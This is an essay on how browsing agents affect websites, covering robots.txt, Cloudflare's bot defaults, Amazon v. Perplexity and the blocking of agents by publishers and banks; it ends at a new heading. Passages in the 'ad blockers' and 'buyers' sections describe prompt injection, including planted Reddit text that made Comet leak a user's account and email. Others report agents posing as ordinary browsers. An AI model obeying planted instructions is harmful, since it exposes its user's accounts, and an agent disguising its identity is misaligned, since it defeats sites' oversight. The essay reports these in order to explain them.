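# What mass use of browsing agents does to websites and the open web

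## How websites, automated visitors and advertising fit together

A browsing agent is an AI system that operates a web browser, or a simpler program that requests web pages, to carry out a task for a person, such as comparing prices or booking a table. The large AI companies now offer these agents to the public. OpenAI launched one, dots, in September 2026 as a rival to Meta's Muse (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026). Each dot runs on its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

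Websites developed around human visitors. Many offer their pages for free and earn money from advertisements beside the text or from goods that some visitors buy. An agent can read the same pages and press the same buttons while nobody looks at the screen. If agents come to make a large share of visits, the income that pays for the pages may shrink, even though agents rely on those pages as much as people do. Bots (automated visitors of every kind, most of them much simpler than an agent) already account for more than half the traffic to sites that use the network company Cloudflare, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

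### What a site learns about a visitor

A browser opens a page by sending a request to a server, the computer that holds the site's pages, and the server sends the page back. The request carries little information. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) distinguishes information a visiting program has to send, mainly the IP address the reply must go to, from information it sends by choice, such as a login. The server can also record a few details itself, such as the local time. After the server sends the page, the site's operator usually cannot tell whether it appeared on someone's screen or went into another program.

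One of the volunteered items is the user-agent string, a line of text in which the visiting program names itself. The program that OpenAI uses to look up pages for ChatGPT's users sends a string containing "ChatGPT-User/1.0". A program can also send a different name. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages online and asked several companies' AI services questions about them. Requests from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, arrived under the names of ordinary Safari and Chrome browsers on a Mac. The researchers could trace these requests to xAI only because they had given each service a page address containing a separate tag.

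Many sites also place a content delivery network (CDN) between themselves and their visitors. A CDN is a company whose servers keep copies of a site's pages, answer many requests in the site's place, and can refuse a request before it reaches the site. More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, according to *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post by its employees Lee and Becker. A change in one company's default settings can therefore alter what bots may reach across a good part of the web.

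### A person buys a dehumidifier

Suppose a shopper types "best dehumidifier for basement" into a search engine. The search engine's server receives the query, the IP address, the browser's user-agent string and usually a cookie, a small identifier that lets the server recognise the same browser from earlier visits. The results page shows some advertisements above a list of links. The search company earns money if the shopper clicks an advertisement. It earns nothing from a click on an ordinary link, and the linked site gains a visitor for free. A visit that comes through a link on another service is called a referral.

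The link leads to a review site that has compared twelve dehumidifiers. The page includes scripts, small programs that the browser runs, and some of these request an advertisement for each empty slot. Advertisers typically bid against one another for the slot while the page loads. The winner's advertisement appears beside the text, and the advertising company counts one ad impression. Many advertisers pay by the thousand impressions. At a hypothetical price of $5 per thousand, one visit to a page with four advertisements brings in two cents before the advertising companies take their share. A site that pays people to test dehumidifiers therefore needs a great many readers. It may also earn a commission when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something.

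The buyer follows such a link. The shop's server then receives requests to load two product pages and the delivery terms, and to add an item to the basket. Next to the dehumidifier, the shop displays drain hoses, an extended warranty and perhaps a rival model whose maker has paid for the position. At checkout the buyer enters a name, an address and a card number. The shop earns a margin on the dehumidifier, and also on a hose if the buyer saw one displayed and added it to the order.

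### An agent buys the same machine

When a buyer tells an assistant to find a quiet dehumidifier for under $250 and order it, the assistant can start from an index of web pages that its own company has built. In that case, no search engine displays results or ads. Part of the advertising money that a search company used to earn may go to the AI company instead. OpenAI, for example, runs a bot that checks web pages that advertisers have submitted as ads on ChatGPT.

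The assistant then consults the review. If it needs only the text, it makes a user-directed fetch, a single page request prompted by what the user has just asked. The review site's server receives the request from the AI company's address instead of the buyer's. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic typically sent one request per question and xAI sent six. Text that appeared only after a script had run never turned up in an answer, which suggests that none of the three ran the page's scripts. An advertisement that a script has to request would presumably not load either, though Chen and colleagues did not test advertisements. The buyer reads a summary in a chat window, and the review site earns nothing unless the buyer clicks through.

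Sometimes the review site's server receives no request. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each answered one customer's question from a copy of the page fetched for another. A site therefore cannot measure its audience from its own logs, even if every bot identifies itself honestly.

At the shop the assistant has to click and type, so it opens the pages in a real browser, which runs their scripts. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a dummy website and used a script on its pages to record how seven browsing agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. This could not have worked if the agents' browsers had ignored scripts. All seven agents searched the dummy shop, filtered the results and filled a basket, and they typically finished a task within three minutes. On a real shop's pages, the paid listing for a rival model may load as usual, and a counter may record an impression that no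 person saw. The shop still sells the dehumidifier but has probably lost the sale of the hose. The review site's commission now depends on whether the agent arrived through its link.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

Different bots handled the two halves of that errand, and a third had already built the index. Wang and colleagues sort AI bots into four kinds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists for site owners that give the names many of these bots use.

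| Kind | What prompts a visit | What it does | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training crawler | The company's own schedule | Collects pages that may go into training a model | GPTBot, ClaudeBot |
| Search crawler | The company's own schedule | Builds an index for answering later questions | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot |
| User-directed fetch | A user's question | Reads a page to answer that question | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User |
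| Browsing agent | A user's task | Moves through a site, clicks, types, sometimes buys | Google-Agent, Claude-Agent, or the name of an ordinary browser |

When a company gives its crawlers separate names, a site can admit some and block others. A newspaper can admit OAI-SearchBot, so that its articles appear in ChatGPT's search answers, and block GPTBot. Not every company offers that choice. Lee and Becker list the main crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft among those that combine search with training. A site that blocks a combined crawler to avoid training also loses its place in search.

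User-directed fetches and browsing agents are less distinct than they appear in the table. Lee and Becker call both "Agent" because each does a job for a person who is often waiting for the result. That grouping makes sense for a publisher, since in both cases the reader never sees the page. The difference matters more to a shop, because a browsing agent can log in and spend money, while a fetch can only read.

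### Where an agent runs and how it reads a page

A browsing agent works in a loop. Its software gives a language model a description of the current page, and the model replies with an instruction, such as to click a button or type 250 in a field. The software carries out the instruction in the browser, then gives the model a description of the changed page. Some agents use the Document Object Model (DOM), the structured list of headings, fields and buttons that a browser builds from the page's code. Others use labelled screenshots, and hybrid agents use both. An agent that works from the code can go straight to the "add to basket" button without an image of the page. An agent that works from screenshots also receives the banner advertisement, though the advertisement may not affect what the agent does.

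The location of the browser matters more to the site. Some agents use a browser in the cloud, on a computer belonging to the AI company or its supplier. Of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, ChatGPT Agent and Manus worked this way. The shop's server then receives the data centre's address, and one company's machines may be shopping for thousands of customers at once. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare describes such an agent as an intermediary, meaning that the site deals with the agent and loses its direct information about the user. Some operators do label these agents. Google, for example, uses the name Google-Agent for agents on its own infrastructure.

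The other five agents in the test, among them Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, ran on the user's own computer. Their requests leave through the home connection, usually under a generic browser name, so the shop cannot tell from the address or the user-agent string that the visitor is software, though typing and scrolling may still give the agent away. A local agent can also use whatever the browser holds. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) mentions stored credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts. This access is convenient for someone who wants the dehumidifier charged to an existing shop account, but it is also a good reason for caution. Anthropic has since given Claude a separate browser inside its app. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*, the main change is that users have finer control over which parts of their online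 identity the agent may use.

### robots.txt

Sites have had a way of giving instructions to bots since 1994. Crawlers were overwhelming the website of Martijn Koster, who proposed that each site keep a plain text file saying which pages automated visitors should leave alone. Search engines took up the idea, and it served as an informal standard for more than twenty years, as *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts. In 2022 it became a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical rules, under the number RFC 9309. The file always has the name robots.txt and always sits at the top level of the site. The dehumidifier shop's file might read:

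```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

In the first two lines, the site owner asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from every page, since every path on a site begins with a slash. The last two lines apply to any bot the file does not name and put only the checkout pages off limits. Under the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a crawler follows the group of lines that names it, or the asterisk group if none does. If two rules in its group conflict, it follows the one that matches more of the page's address. If the site has no such file, the crawler may request anything, but if a server failure prevents it from getting the file, it must treat the whole site as off limits.

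Robots.txt works only if the crawler cooperates. According to the robots.txt standard, its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and sites that want real protection should use a password or something similar. A bot that ignores the file can still fetch the page. A shop that lists a private folder in the file also reveals the folder's location to anyone who reads it. To keep a bot out, the site or its CDN has to recognise it and refuse the request. The standard addresses crawlers, such as those used by search engines, and companies disagree about whether it also covers a fetch that a user has asked for.

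### Crawling in return for referrals

A search crawler uses a site's server capacity and copies its pages. Sites put up with this because the search engine showed only a title and a line or two from each page, so anyone who wanted the rest had to click. These clicks, called referrals, brought the site ad impressions or sales. Lee and Becker describe the deal as "we crawl you, and you get referrals" and say that it held for 30 years until AI companies stopped keeping their side of it. Cloudflare has an interest in that account because it sells tools for blocking and charging bots, but the description of the old deal is fair enough.

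The newer automated visitors don't fit this bargain well. A training crawler copies pages and sends no visitors back. A user-directed fetch may produce an answer with a link, which the user may not follow. A browsing agent can bring a shop a paying customer but doesn't bring a review site any readers. Lee and Becker announced that domains joining Cloudflare from 15 September 2026 would, by default, allow search crawlers on every page but block training crawlers and agents from pages that display advertisements. They reason that an advertisement on a page is a sign that the owner expected a person to see it.

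People disagree about how sites should treat these visitors. The documentation of OpenAI and Google leans toward the view that an agent acts for its user, who may send it to any page they could open themselves. Cloudflare argues that each site should decide which agents enter, because the site bears the loss when a visit goes wrong or earns nothing. Others fear, and Cloudflare acknowledges the danger, that blocking agents will close the web to everyone, because a check strict enough to stop software may also require people to have an account or an approved device.

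## The case for letting people send an agent wherever they can go

Amazon demanded that the AI search company Perplexity stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for users. Perplexity responded in November 2025 with a statement titled "Bullying is not innovation", which accused Amazon of denying people the "right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity argued that such an assistant differs from a crawler because it has "exactly the same permissions you have" and works only when its user asks. Perplexity is not a neutral party, since it makes the assistant, but civil liberties groups and academics have since made the case more carefully.

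### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: A person may visit a public web page or use an account of their own.

Premise 2: That person may choose the software they do it with.

Premise 3: An agent acting on the person's instructions is software of this kind.

Conclusion: A site that admits the person should admit the agent.

Hardly anyone disputes that a person may open a public page, but accounts are less simple because customers accept the site's terms when they open one. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents". eBay could say that its customers only ever had a right to use their accounts under its terms. The case for allowing agents therefore depends on the claim that a site's terms should not restrict the customer's choice of software.

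People who build browsers have long held a similar view. Their old name for a browser is "user agent", and they mean fairly literally that it acts for the user. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, describes a long-running dispute in which site owners want browsers to display pages as intended, advertisements included, while users want to block, translate or rearrange what they see. The author, who used to work at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sides with the users and cites the design principles of the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, which put user needs first. Those principles guide the people who write web standards, but they don't oblige a shop to serve every program that requests a page.

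The claim that an agent is just the user's software gets its most detailed defence in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group, filed the brief with Mozilla and others in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. They stress that only Perplexity's browser, Comet, contacts Amazon, and that it runs on the user's own computer. Perplexity's servers work out what Comet's assistant should click, but they learn about the page only from the user's computer and never receive the user's password. Perplexity argued, in a comparison quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court*, that Apple has not visited Amazon when someone opens Amazon in Safari. EFF reports that in August 2026 an appeals court accepted much of this reasoning and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

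But Comet, unlike Safari, relies on Perplexity's servers to decide what to click, so Perplexity does more than supply software that the user operates alone. EFF's description also doesn't fit cloud agents such as ChatGPT Agent, whose requests don't come from the user's computer. And EFF was arguing for something narrower than the conclusion above. Its brief asked the court not to make a toolmaker liable under an anti-hacking law, and a reader could agree with that and still think Amazon is allowed to block Comet.

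Even if Perplexity is no hacker, it takes a moral argument to show that Amazon should let its agent in. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make one in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They argue that people entitled to use a service "should ordinarily be able to exercise that access through user-authorized agents". In their view, the agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises its user's. They compare it to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, where blocking the relative means blocking the patient. The comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it is, since the patient cannot act alone and a shopper usually can.

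Pattison and colleagues also address a harder objection, that if a site may forbid subscribers to lend their accounts to friends, it may also forbid them to lend their accounts to agents. They answer that the friend gets something he or she might otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent was never going to buy a subscription. That is true of the software, but the company that runs it might have bought one. When a company reuses one customer's page to answer another customer, as Chen and colleagues observed, this looks much like sharing a subscription. Pattison and colleagues would presumably object to this too, because they say that an agent collecting training data for its maker has exceeded what its user authorised.

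### Ad blockers, screen readers and password managers

Supporters often point to older tools that also stand between a person and a page. The American Civil Liberties Union argues in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that Amazon's complaint would apply to almost any program that works on pages a customer has logged in to see. It lists ad blockers, screen readers, translation tools and price trackers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation adds password managers. Both groups are right that a rule against automation itself would cover all of these tools, but an agent resembles each of them only in part.

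An ad blocker is the closest comparison on revenue. A person who reads the dehumidifier review with a blocker on produces no ad impressions, and neither does an agent that fetches only the text. Pattison and colleagues conclude that a site has no more right to ban the agent than to dictate how a person displays the page. But the person with the blocker still sees the site's name and may come back, subscribe, or follow a link that earns the site a commission. When an agent reads the page and writes a summary, no one is on the site to do those things. Also, people are free to run ad blockers, but sites have never been obliged to serve them, and some news sites refuse to show an article until the reader turns the blocker off. The comparison therefore gives more support to a person's right to use an agent than to a site's duty to admit it.

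A screen reader turns a page's code into speech for someone who cannot see the screen. An agent that works from the code does something similar, and a site owner who accepts screen readers can't reasonably object to agents merely because nobody looks at the layout. But a blind user still listens to each page at a human pace and makes each choice. Blocking a screen reader also shuts its user out completely, while most people who send an agent could do the task themselves. The comparison holds fully for people who can't use a mouse or follow a long form, because an agent gives them the access that a screen reader gives a blind user.

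People already trust software such as password managers with access to their accounts. In July 2026 one of these, 1Password, began signing Claude in to websites without revealing the password to the model (Mitchell, 2026, *1Password launches Claude browser login for AI agents*). But unlike a password manager, an agent keeps working after login. It reads text that strangers wrote and may mistake some of it for instructions from its user, an attack called prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and instructions planted there led the assistant to give an attacker the user's Perplexity account and email from the user's Gmail. Educated Guesswork also points out that ordinary browser flaws can do comparable damage and that shops don't sue browser makers over them. This is a fair reply to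 Amazon, but browser makers know how to patch ordinary flaws, while the blog concedes that nobody entirely knows how to prevent prompt injection.

### What buyers stand to gain

"Why Can't Your AI Agent Book a Flight?", a January 2026 essay by the economists Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin, considers the buyer's side. Comparing sellers takes time, so most shoppers look only at a few options near the top of a page, and a platform can charge sellers for those positions. According to PPC Land's summary of the argument, an agent can go through thousands of options on several platforms without being swayed by their order or by sponsored labels. If enough buyers used such agents, sellers would gain less by paying for position and more by offering a better price.

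Fradkin had developed the general theory with four co-authors, including Shahidi and Rusak. *The Coasean Singularity* describes agents as a way to cut transaction costs, the time and money that people spend finding a seller, agreeing terms and checking that they got what they paid for. An agent can request many quotes at once and take on searches that no person would have thought worth the time. Fradkin was working for Amazon at the time, according to a disclosure in the chapter, so the case for outside agents does not come only from Amazon's rivals.

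Imas and Fradkin worry that platforms will block "bring-your-own" agents and allow only "bowling-shoe agents", named after the shoes a bowling alley hands out for use on its own lanes. According to EFF, Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon and doesn't compare prices with other shops. EFF also cites an estimate by Charles Duan, a legal scholar, that airlines have cost travellers $7.3 billion a year by hampering fare comparison services. Duan's estimate suggests how much money can depend on easy comparison, but it covers sites that people read for themselves, so it doesn't measure how much agents would save.

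A buyer who uses an agent may still be steered towards particular sellers. OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, so the company that supplies the agent may have its own reasons to favour a seller. Sellers can also try to influence the agent directly. Educated Guesswork explains that the owner of a holiday flat could hide instructions in a photograph on a booking site so that agents choose that flat over its neighbours. Shahidi and colleagues themselves expect some sellers to make prices harder to compare, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. These pressures seem likely to reduce the gain to buyers without eliminating it, but the gain depends on agents that serve the buyer's interests and are hard to fool.

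Imas and Fradkin want the law to let people use an agent on any platform they can use themselves. According to Rinehart, they would require the agent to work through the user's own browser and credentials, act only at the user's direction, identify itself as an AI agent, and take no more data than the transaction needs. They argue that people may already hire a personal shopper, so the law should treat an AI one the same way.

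### What agents and sites would owe each other

Comet does not meet the condition about identification, because it gives its name as Chrome. Educated Guesswork partly defends this. Sites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers have used one another's names for years, and Chrome's user-agent string mentions both Mozilla and Safari. An agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, so its maker has little reason to be honest unless sites accept some limit on blocking.

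Pattison and colleagues propose to settle this with duties on both sides. Agents would have to identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them, though without naming the user on pages that anyone may read anonymously. Sites would have to disclose which agents they block and why. They could restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, using the mildest measure that would reduce it, and only if the restriction did more good than harm. Good reasons would include server load, fraud, other people's privacy and the wish to keep a support group for humans, but not protecting the site's own agent from competition. Pattison and colleagues accept that American law currently imposes no general duty on companies to help their rivals, and they ask legislators to change the rules, beginning with disclosure.

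Supporters of open access also answer the objection that it would undermine the economics of the web. They grant that agents may never load an advertisement, let alone show one to a person. But they find this objection unconvincing when it comes from large platforms, which publishers have long accused of taking their content and revenue. Advertising beside articles arguably stopped working once platforms captured most people's attention, and on this view agents only displace platforms that had already displaced the publishers. Publishers could earn new income from licensing deals with AI companies and from very small payments for single pages. People have never liked deciding whether an article is worth three cents, and an agent could decide for them. If advertising collapsed before such payments matured, sites could fall back on restrictions that reflect their costs.

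Most of this is a better reply to Amazon than to the site that tested the dehumidifiers. That site never captured attention on a platform's scale, and the licensing deals Pattison and colleagues cite went mainly to large news and magazine publishers. The fallback is also less secure than it sounds, because elsewhere in the paper they say that preserving advertising revenue "may also turn out to be" an illegitimate reason to block agents. A small publisher that loses only advertising revenue could not tell from the paper whether it may block them.

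### Acting at a scale no person could

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects to treating an agent as a stand-in for one person, because a human shopper is "rate-limited by biology" while software can run as many copies of itself as its owner will pay for. Shops built their systems assuming that customers are slow. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent handling one user's query may generate twenty times the traffic of a human visitor. Rinehart adds that a human travel agent owes legal duties to the client, and that forcing sites to accept software agents would be premature until someone has worked out comparable safeguards.

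Wikipedia faced a mild version of this problem in March 2026, when an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing articles and writing new ones. Volunteers noticed, and they banned the agent after it identified itself as an AI. Hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check new edits. Pattison and colleagues think the ban was entirely proper. They defend an agent that does what its user could have done, but they would let a site restrict any agent that causes harm through speed or volume. They accept evidence from safety tests as well as past incidents, so a site could act before any damage occurs. They add that most of the current load comes from training crawlers, which their principles would not protect.

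This reply works well against a single agent that sends too many requests. A restaurant could limit each customer to one check of its booking page per minute, which is milder than banning agents and probably just as effective. The reply works less well when many agents cause harm together, though each one's requests are reasonable. If a thousand diners each tell an agent to watch for a cancelled table, every request is one that a patient person could have made, yet people who look for themselves would almost never find a table. The restaurant would have a good case for a restriction under the proportionality rule, but it would have to make that case, and so would every volunteer project and two-person review site in a similar position. Amazon can afford the lawyers and engineers to show that a restriction is necessary, but a small site may have to put up with the agents because it can't.

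## The case for letting each site decide which agents enter

People who favour site control think that making a restaurant justify each restriction on agents puts the burden on the wrong party. They argue that the restaurant pays for its booking page and loses money when diners don't turn up, so it may choose which software uses the page without explaining its choice to the software's maker.

### What a site pays for and answers for

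The simplest argument is cost. The review site paid people to test twelve dehumidifiers and pays for the server that delivers the results. Bots add to the server bill. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare wades into the battle over AI consent and compensation* lists hosting, bandwidth and overage fees, and mentions a major sports site that reportedly had 13 million AI-bot visits a month but just 600 human users. Crawlers probably made most of those visits, so the ratio is a poor guide to what agents cost, but it shows why an owner would want the right to refuse. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, gives a local newsroom's complaint that bots repurpose journalism for their users without giving credit. Even Tori Noble, who argued on Techdirt in June 2026 against locking bots out, accepts that they can slow a site down or take it offline, and finds many of the owners' money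 worries understandable.

A site also bears the consequences when a visit goes wrong. An agent might order the wrong dehumidifier, or a thief might use a stolen password to send an agent into a customer's shop account. If the customer disputes the charge, the shop may lose both the money and the goods. If the agent leaks the addresses and past orders stored in the account, the customer may well blame the shop for that too.

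Shops run automatic checks to catch stolen accounts, and Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* explains why agents trigger false alarms. One check, called "impossible travel", flags an account that appears in two distant places within too short a time. A customer who logs in from Ohio and then sends a cloud agent running in Ireland could set it off. Other checks rely on customers clicking at human speed and using one device each. The shop can loosen these checks, which helps thieves, or keep the agent out. Gradient invests in companies that build browser agents, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the trouble agents cause.

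Finally, supporters argue that the site offered access on terms an agent doesn't meet. This argument is clearest when the visitor has an account. According to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *亞馬遜、Yelp聯手金融航空業 築牆封殺AI購物助手*, Amazon maintains that unauthorised assistants breach conditions its customers accepted. Visitors to an open page usually haven't agreed to anything. The publisher expected them to be human, but that is a weaker basis for objecting than an agreement, so the publisher has to rely more on the argument from cost.

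A site can decide which agents enter without keeping all software out. Cloudflare wrote in April 2026 that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A review site, for example, may well welcome a search crawler and ban a person who posts spam.

### The Intermediation Principle

In November 2026, Cloudflare set out a general rule for such cases in Bryan Becker's post *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*. The post mainly concerns agents that a company hosts in the cloud, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Becker's "Intermediation Principle", as Rijo quotes it, is that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Roughly, a shop and a customer owe each other the same things whether the customer visits directly or sends an agent.

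When a buyer visits the dehumidifier shop directly, the shop can recognise a returning customer, apply a loyalty discount, or close the account after a run of false refund claims. If the buyer sends Muse instead, the shop may not know which of Meta's users the order is for. Under the principle, the shop should still be able to do all three. Becker adds that the agent and the company running it must also be accountable, "because an Agent can do what no User could".

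The post lists 14 problems that agents create for sites, and Becker argues that sites pay for nearly all of them. The losses Rijo describes are of a few kinds:

- **Fraud and disputes.** A customer contests a purchase that an agent made, or someone misuses a password through an agent.
- **Lost knowledge of the customer.** A loyal buyer and a known cheat can look identical when both use the same agent.
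- **Lost income.** A person gets the contents of an article without visiting the site or seeing an advertisement.

Like Rinehart, Becker also points out that sites planned their capacity around human limits.

Cloudflare's own argument supports setting conditions on agents better than it supports a flat ban. Becker wants sites to have tools to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent, and a site that refuses every agent does not serve that user. Becker also doubts that refusal can last. A site could once block an intermediary and ask the visitor to switch it off, but this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". The post gives no date for that and no figure for current agent traffic.

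The phrase "business relationship" also covers very different cases. A bank clearly has one with its depositors, but a site that reviews dehumidifiers barely has one with a reader who arrives from a search result, and readers with ad blockers have been skipping ads for years. When Cloudflare counts an article read without an ad view as a loss that should be corrected, it assumes that the reader owed the site some attention. One could accept the principle for banks and shops and still doubt it for open pages.

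Cloudflare sells the controls it recommends, and would have less to sell if sites had to admit every agent. In September it promised site owners tools to "see who's visiting, decide who gets in, and charge for access". The day before Becker's post appeared, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) described new controls that let customers act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

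Still, people outside the company share part of its reasoning. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) call it naive to treat an agent as simply another user. They compare agents to brokers and estate agents, who act for a client with incomplete information and may unintentionally go against the client's wishes. This is a good reason not to assume that an agent inherits all its user's permissions. But it doesn't show that the site should decide, and Komaitis and Chowdhury call for a new layer of the internet that protects human agency.

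### Publishers' allowlists

Several publishers have acted on this view by turning their robots.txt files into allowlists, which name the bots a site accepts and ask all others to stay away. Most robots.txt files instead name the bots a site doesn't want and leave the rest free to enter. Dow Jones switched to an allowlist in May 2026 for its consumer news sites, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and *MarketWatch*, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). The *Journal*'s list has more than 60 names, among them search crawlers and three bots run by OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp.

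Nolly Evans, Dow Jones's chief development officer, told Deck that the company adopted its new policy because bots, which once helped people discover its articles, increasingly summarise or otherwise benefit from them "without a relationship in place". Evans said Dow Jones was using the policy to tell other companies that they must negotiate for access. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said the company would try to persuade AI firms to pay for its journalism, "or we'll sue you".

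*The Atlantic* told a trade publication in late 2025 that it admits only bots that come with a licensing deal or send it significant traffic. Reuters and *Time* had adopted allowlists by June 2026, which *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) describes as adding friction to scraping. The magazine publisher People Inc. began refusing unapproved bots outright at the start of 2026, and the number of different bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

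Few publishers have followed these prominent names. Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, examined the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites and found that about 2% disallow all bots by default. That is about 20 sites, and many of them belong to News Corp, so even fewer owners have made this choice. Milder restrictions are more common. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites restrict AI training. Gavin King, the head of Known Agents, thinks that many publishers who want to restrict AI bots haven't made full use of robots.txt. His company sells tools for controlling bots, but the 2% figure supports his view.

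The count could miss publishers that block on the server, as People Inc. does. It is also better evidence about crawlers than about browsing agents, since a line in robots.txt will not keep out an agent that identifies itself as Chrome.

### Amazon, Yelp, Delta and the banks

The companies that blocked agents in autumn 2026 were more often concerned about accounts and purchases. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from its Muse assistant, and that Meta refused. Amazon blocked Muse in September, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). According to 何, Amazon complained specifically that Muse did not identify itself as an AI while browsing and had no authorisation to enter customers' accounts.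 Amazon presumably meant that Muse lacked Amazon's authorisation, since customers who sent Muse to shop had given theirs.

Meta replied that a business loses customers when it turns away their personal agents. Neely's (2026) *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* includes this reply in a summary of The Verge's October report on the blocks. Meta's commercial warning is fair, but Amazon may expect most of those customers to return and shop for themselves. Amazon also blocked Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, within two months of blocking Muse.

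Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, says it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026). Its licensing deals with AI companies, including OpenAI and Perplexity, should bring in tens of millions of dollars a year.

JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab barred unauthorised agents from customer accounts, citing security. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm stops dozens of attempts a week by AI assistants to move customers' money. This is the most concrete evidence of risk that any of these companies offered. But the figure doesn't distinguish thieves' agents from agents acting on their owners' instructions, and it could include both.

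Delta stopped agents from booking tickets. It said that no partner currently lets outside assistants buy or book flights for its customers, and it was still evaluating the technology. Booking Holdings, the travel company, declined to work with agents because it could not guarantee that a hotel room would still be available, verify who the traveller was, or sort out cancellations across several orders.

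Some sites block agents without intending to. Users reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak, and Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that some sites mistake agents for scrapers. A list of sites where agents fail will therefore overstate how many owners decided to refuse them.

### Whether security is a pretext

Critics suspect that some of these companies have other reasons. An article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), makes the accusation in its title, which translates roughly as "Banks are blocking AI agents for fear of losing $1.6 trillion in deposits, not of theft". JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold that sum in accounts that pay no interest. Customers leave it there mostly because moving money is a chore, which an agent could do for them. Paying 1.5% to keep the deposits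 would cost the banks about $24 billion a year. The article makes a similar argument about airlines, which sell seat upgrades and baggage during booking, and about shops, which sell advertising beside their search results.

Some of the companies' conduct fits this suspicion. Amazon asked Meta to make Muse identify itself, but also to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Google already labels the agents it runs in the cloud, so if Amazon blocks those as well, a lack of labelling cannot be its only reason. Amazon also has its own assistant, Rufus, and Schwab steers customers towards one called Charley.

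The banks' motives are harder to determine. They still let customers use services such as Plaid, which connects outside software to bank accounts, to show an agent their balances. An agent that can only read a balance can't steal the money, but it also can't move it to a bank that pays more interest. The limit would therefore suit a bank worried about losing deposits as well as one worried about theft. Schwab is building its own controlled connection for AI assistants, which may be more informative. If outside agents can eventually use it to make transfers that customers have approved, security will look like a much more plausible reason for the limit.

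Supporters of site control can accept most of this without changing their position. The risk of theft is real even if the bank also has money at stake, and prompt injection could do a lot of damage in a brokerage account. They can also argue that protecting revenue is a good reason in itself. A cinema forbids outside popcorn because its own popcorn helps pay for the film, and few people think the rule needs a safety argument. Dow Jones and Yelp did not offer a safety argument for theirs. Neely calls Yelp's rule "a price list, not a principle", but a business that may decide who enters may presumably also charge for entry.

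This reply depends on people being able to go elsewhere. Travellers who want to use an agent can switch from Booking, which refused to work with agents, to Expedia, which chose to. The reply is less convincing for Amazon, whose customers may not find the same range in another shop. It is weakest for the banks if 虎嗅网 is right about their motive, because they would then be trying to keep accounts hard to move, and that difficulty is what stops customers from leaving.

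## The case that blocking agents will close the web to everyone

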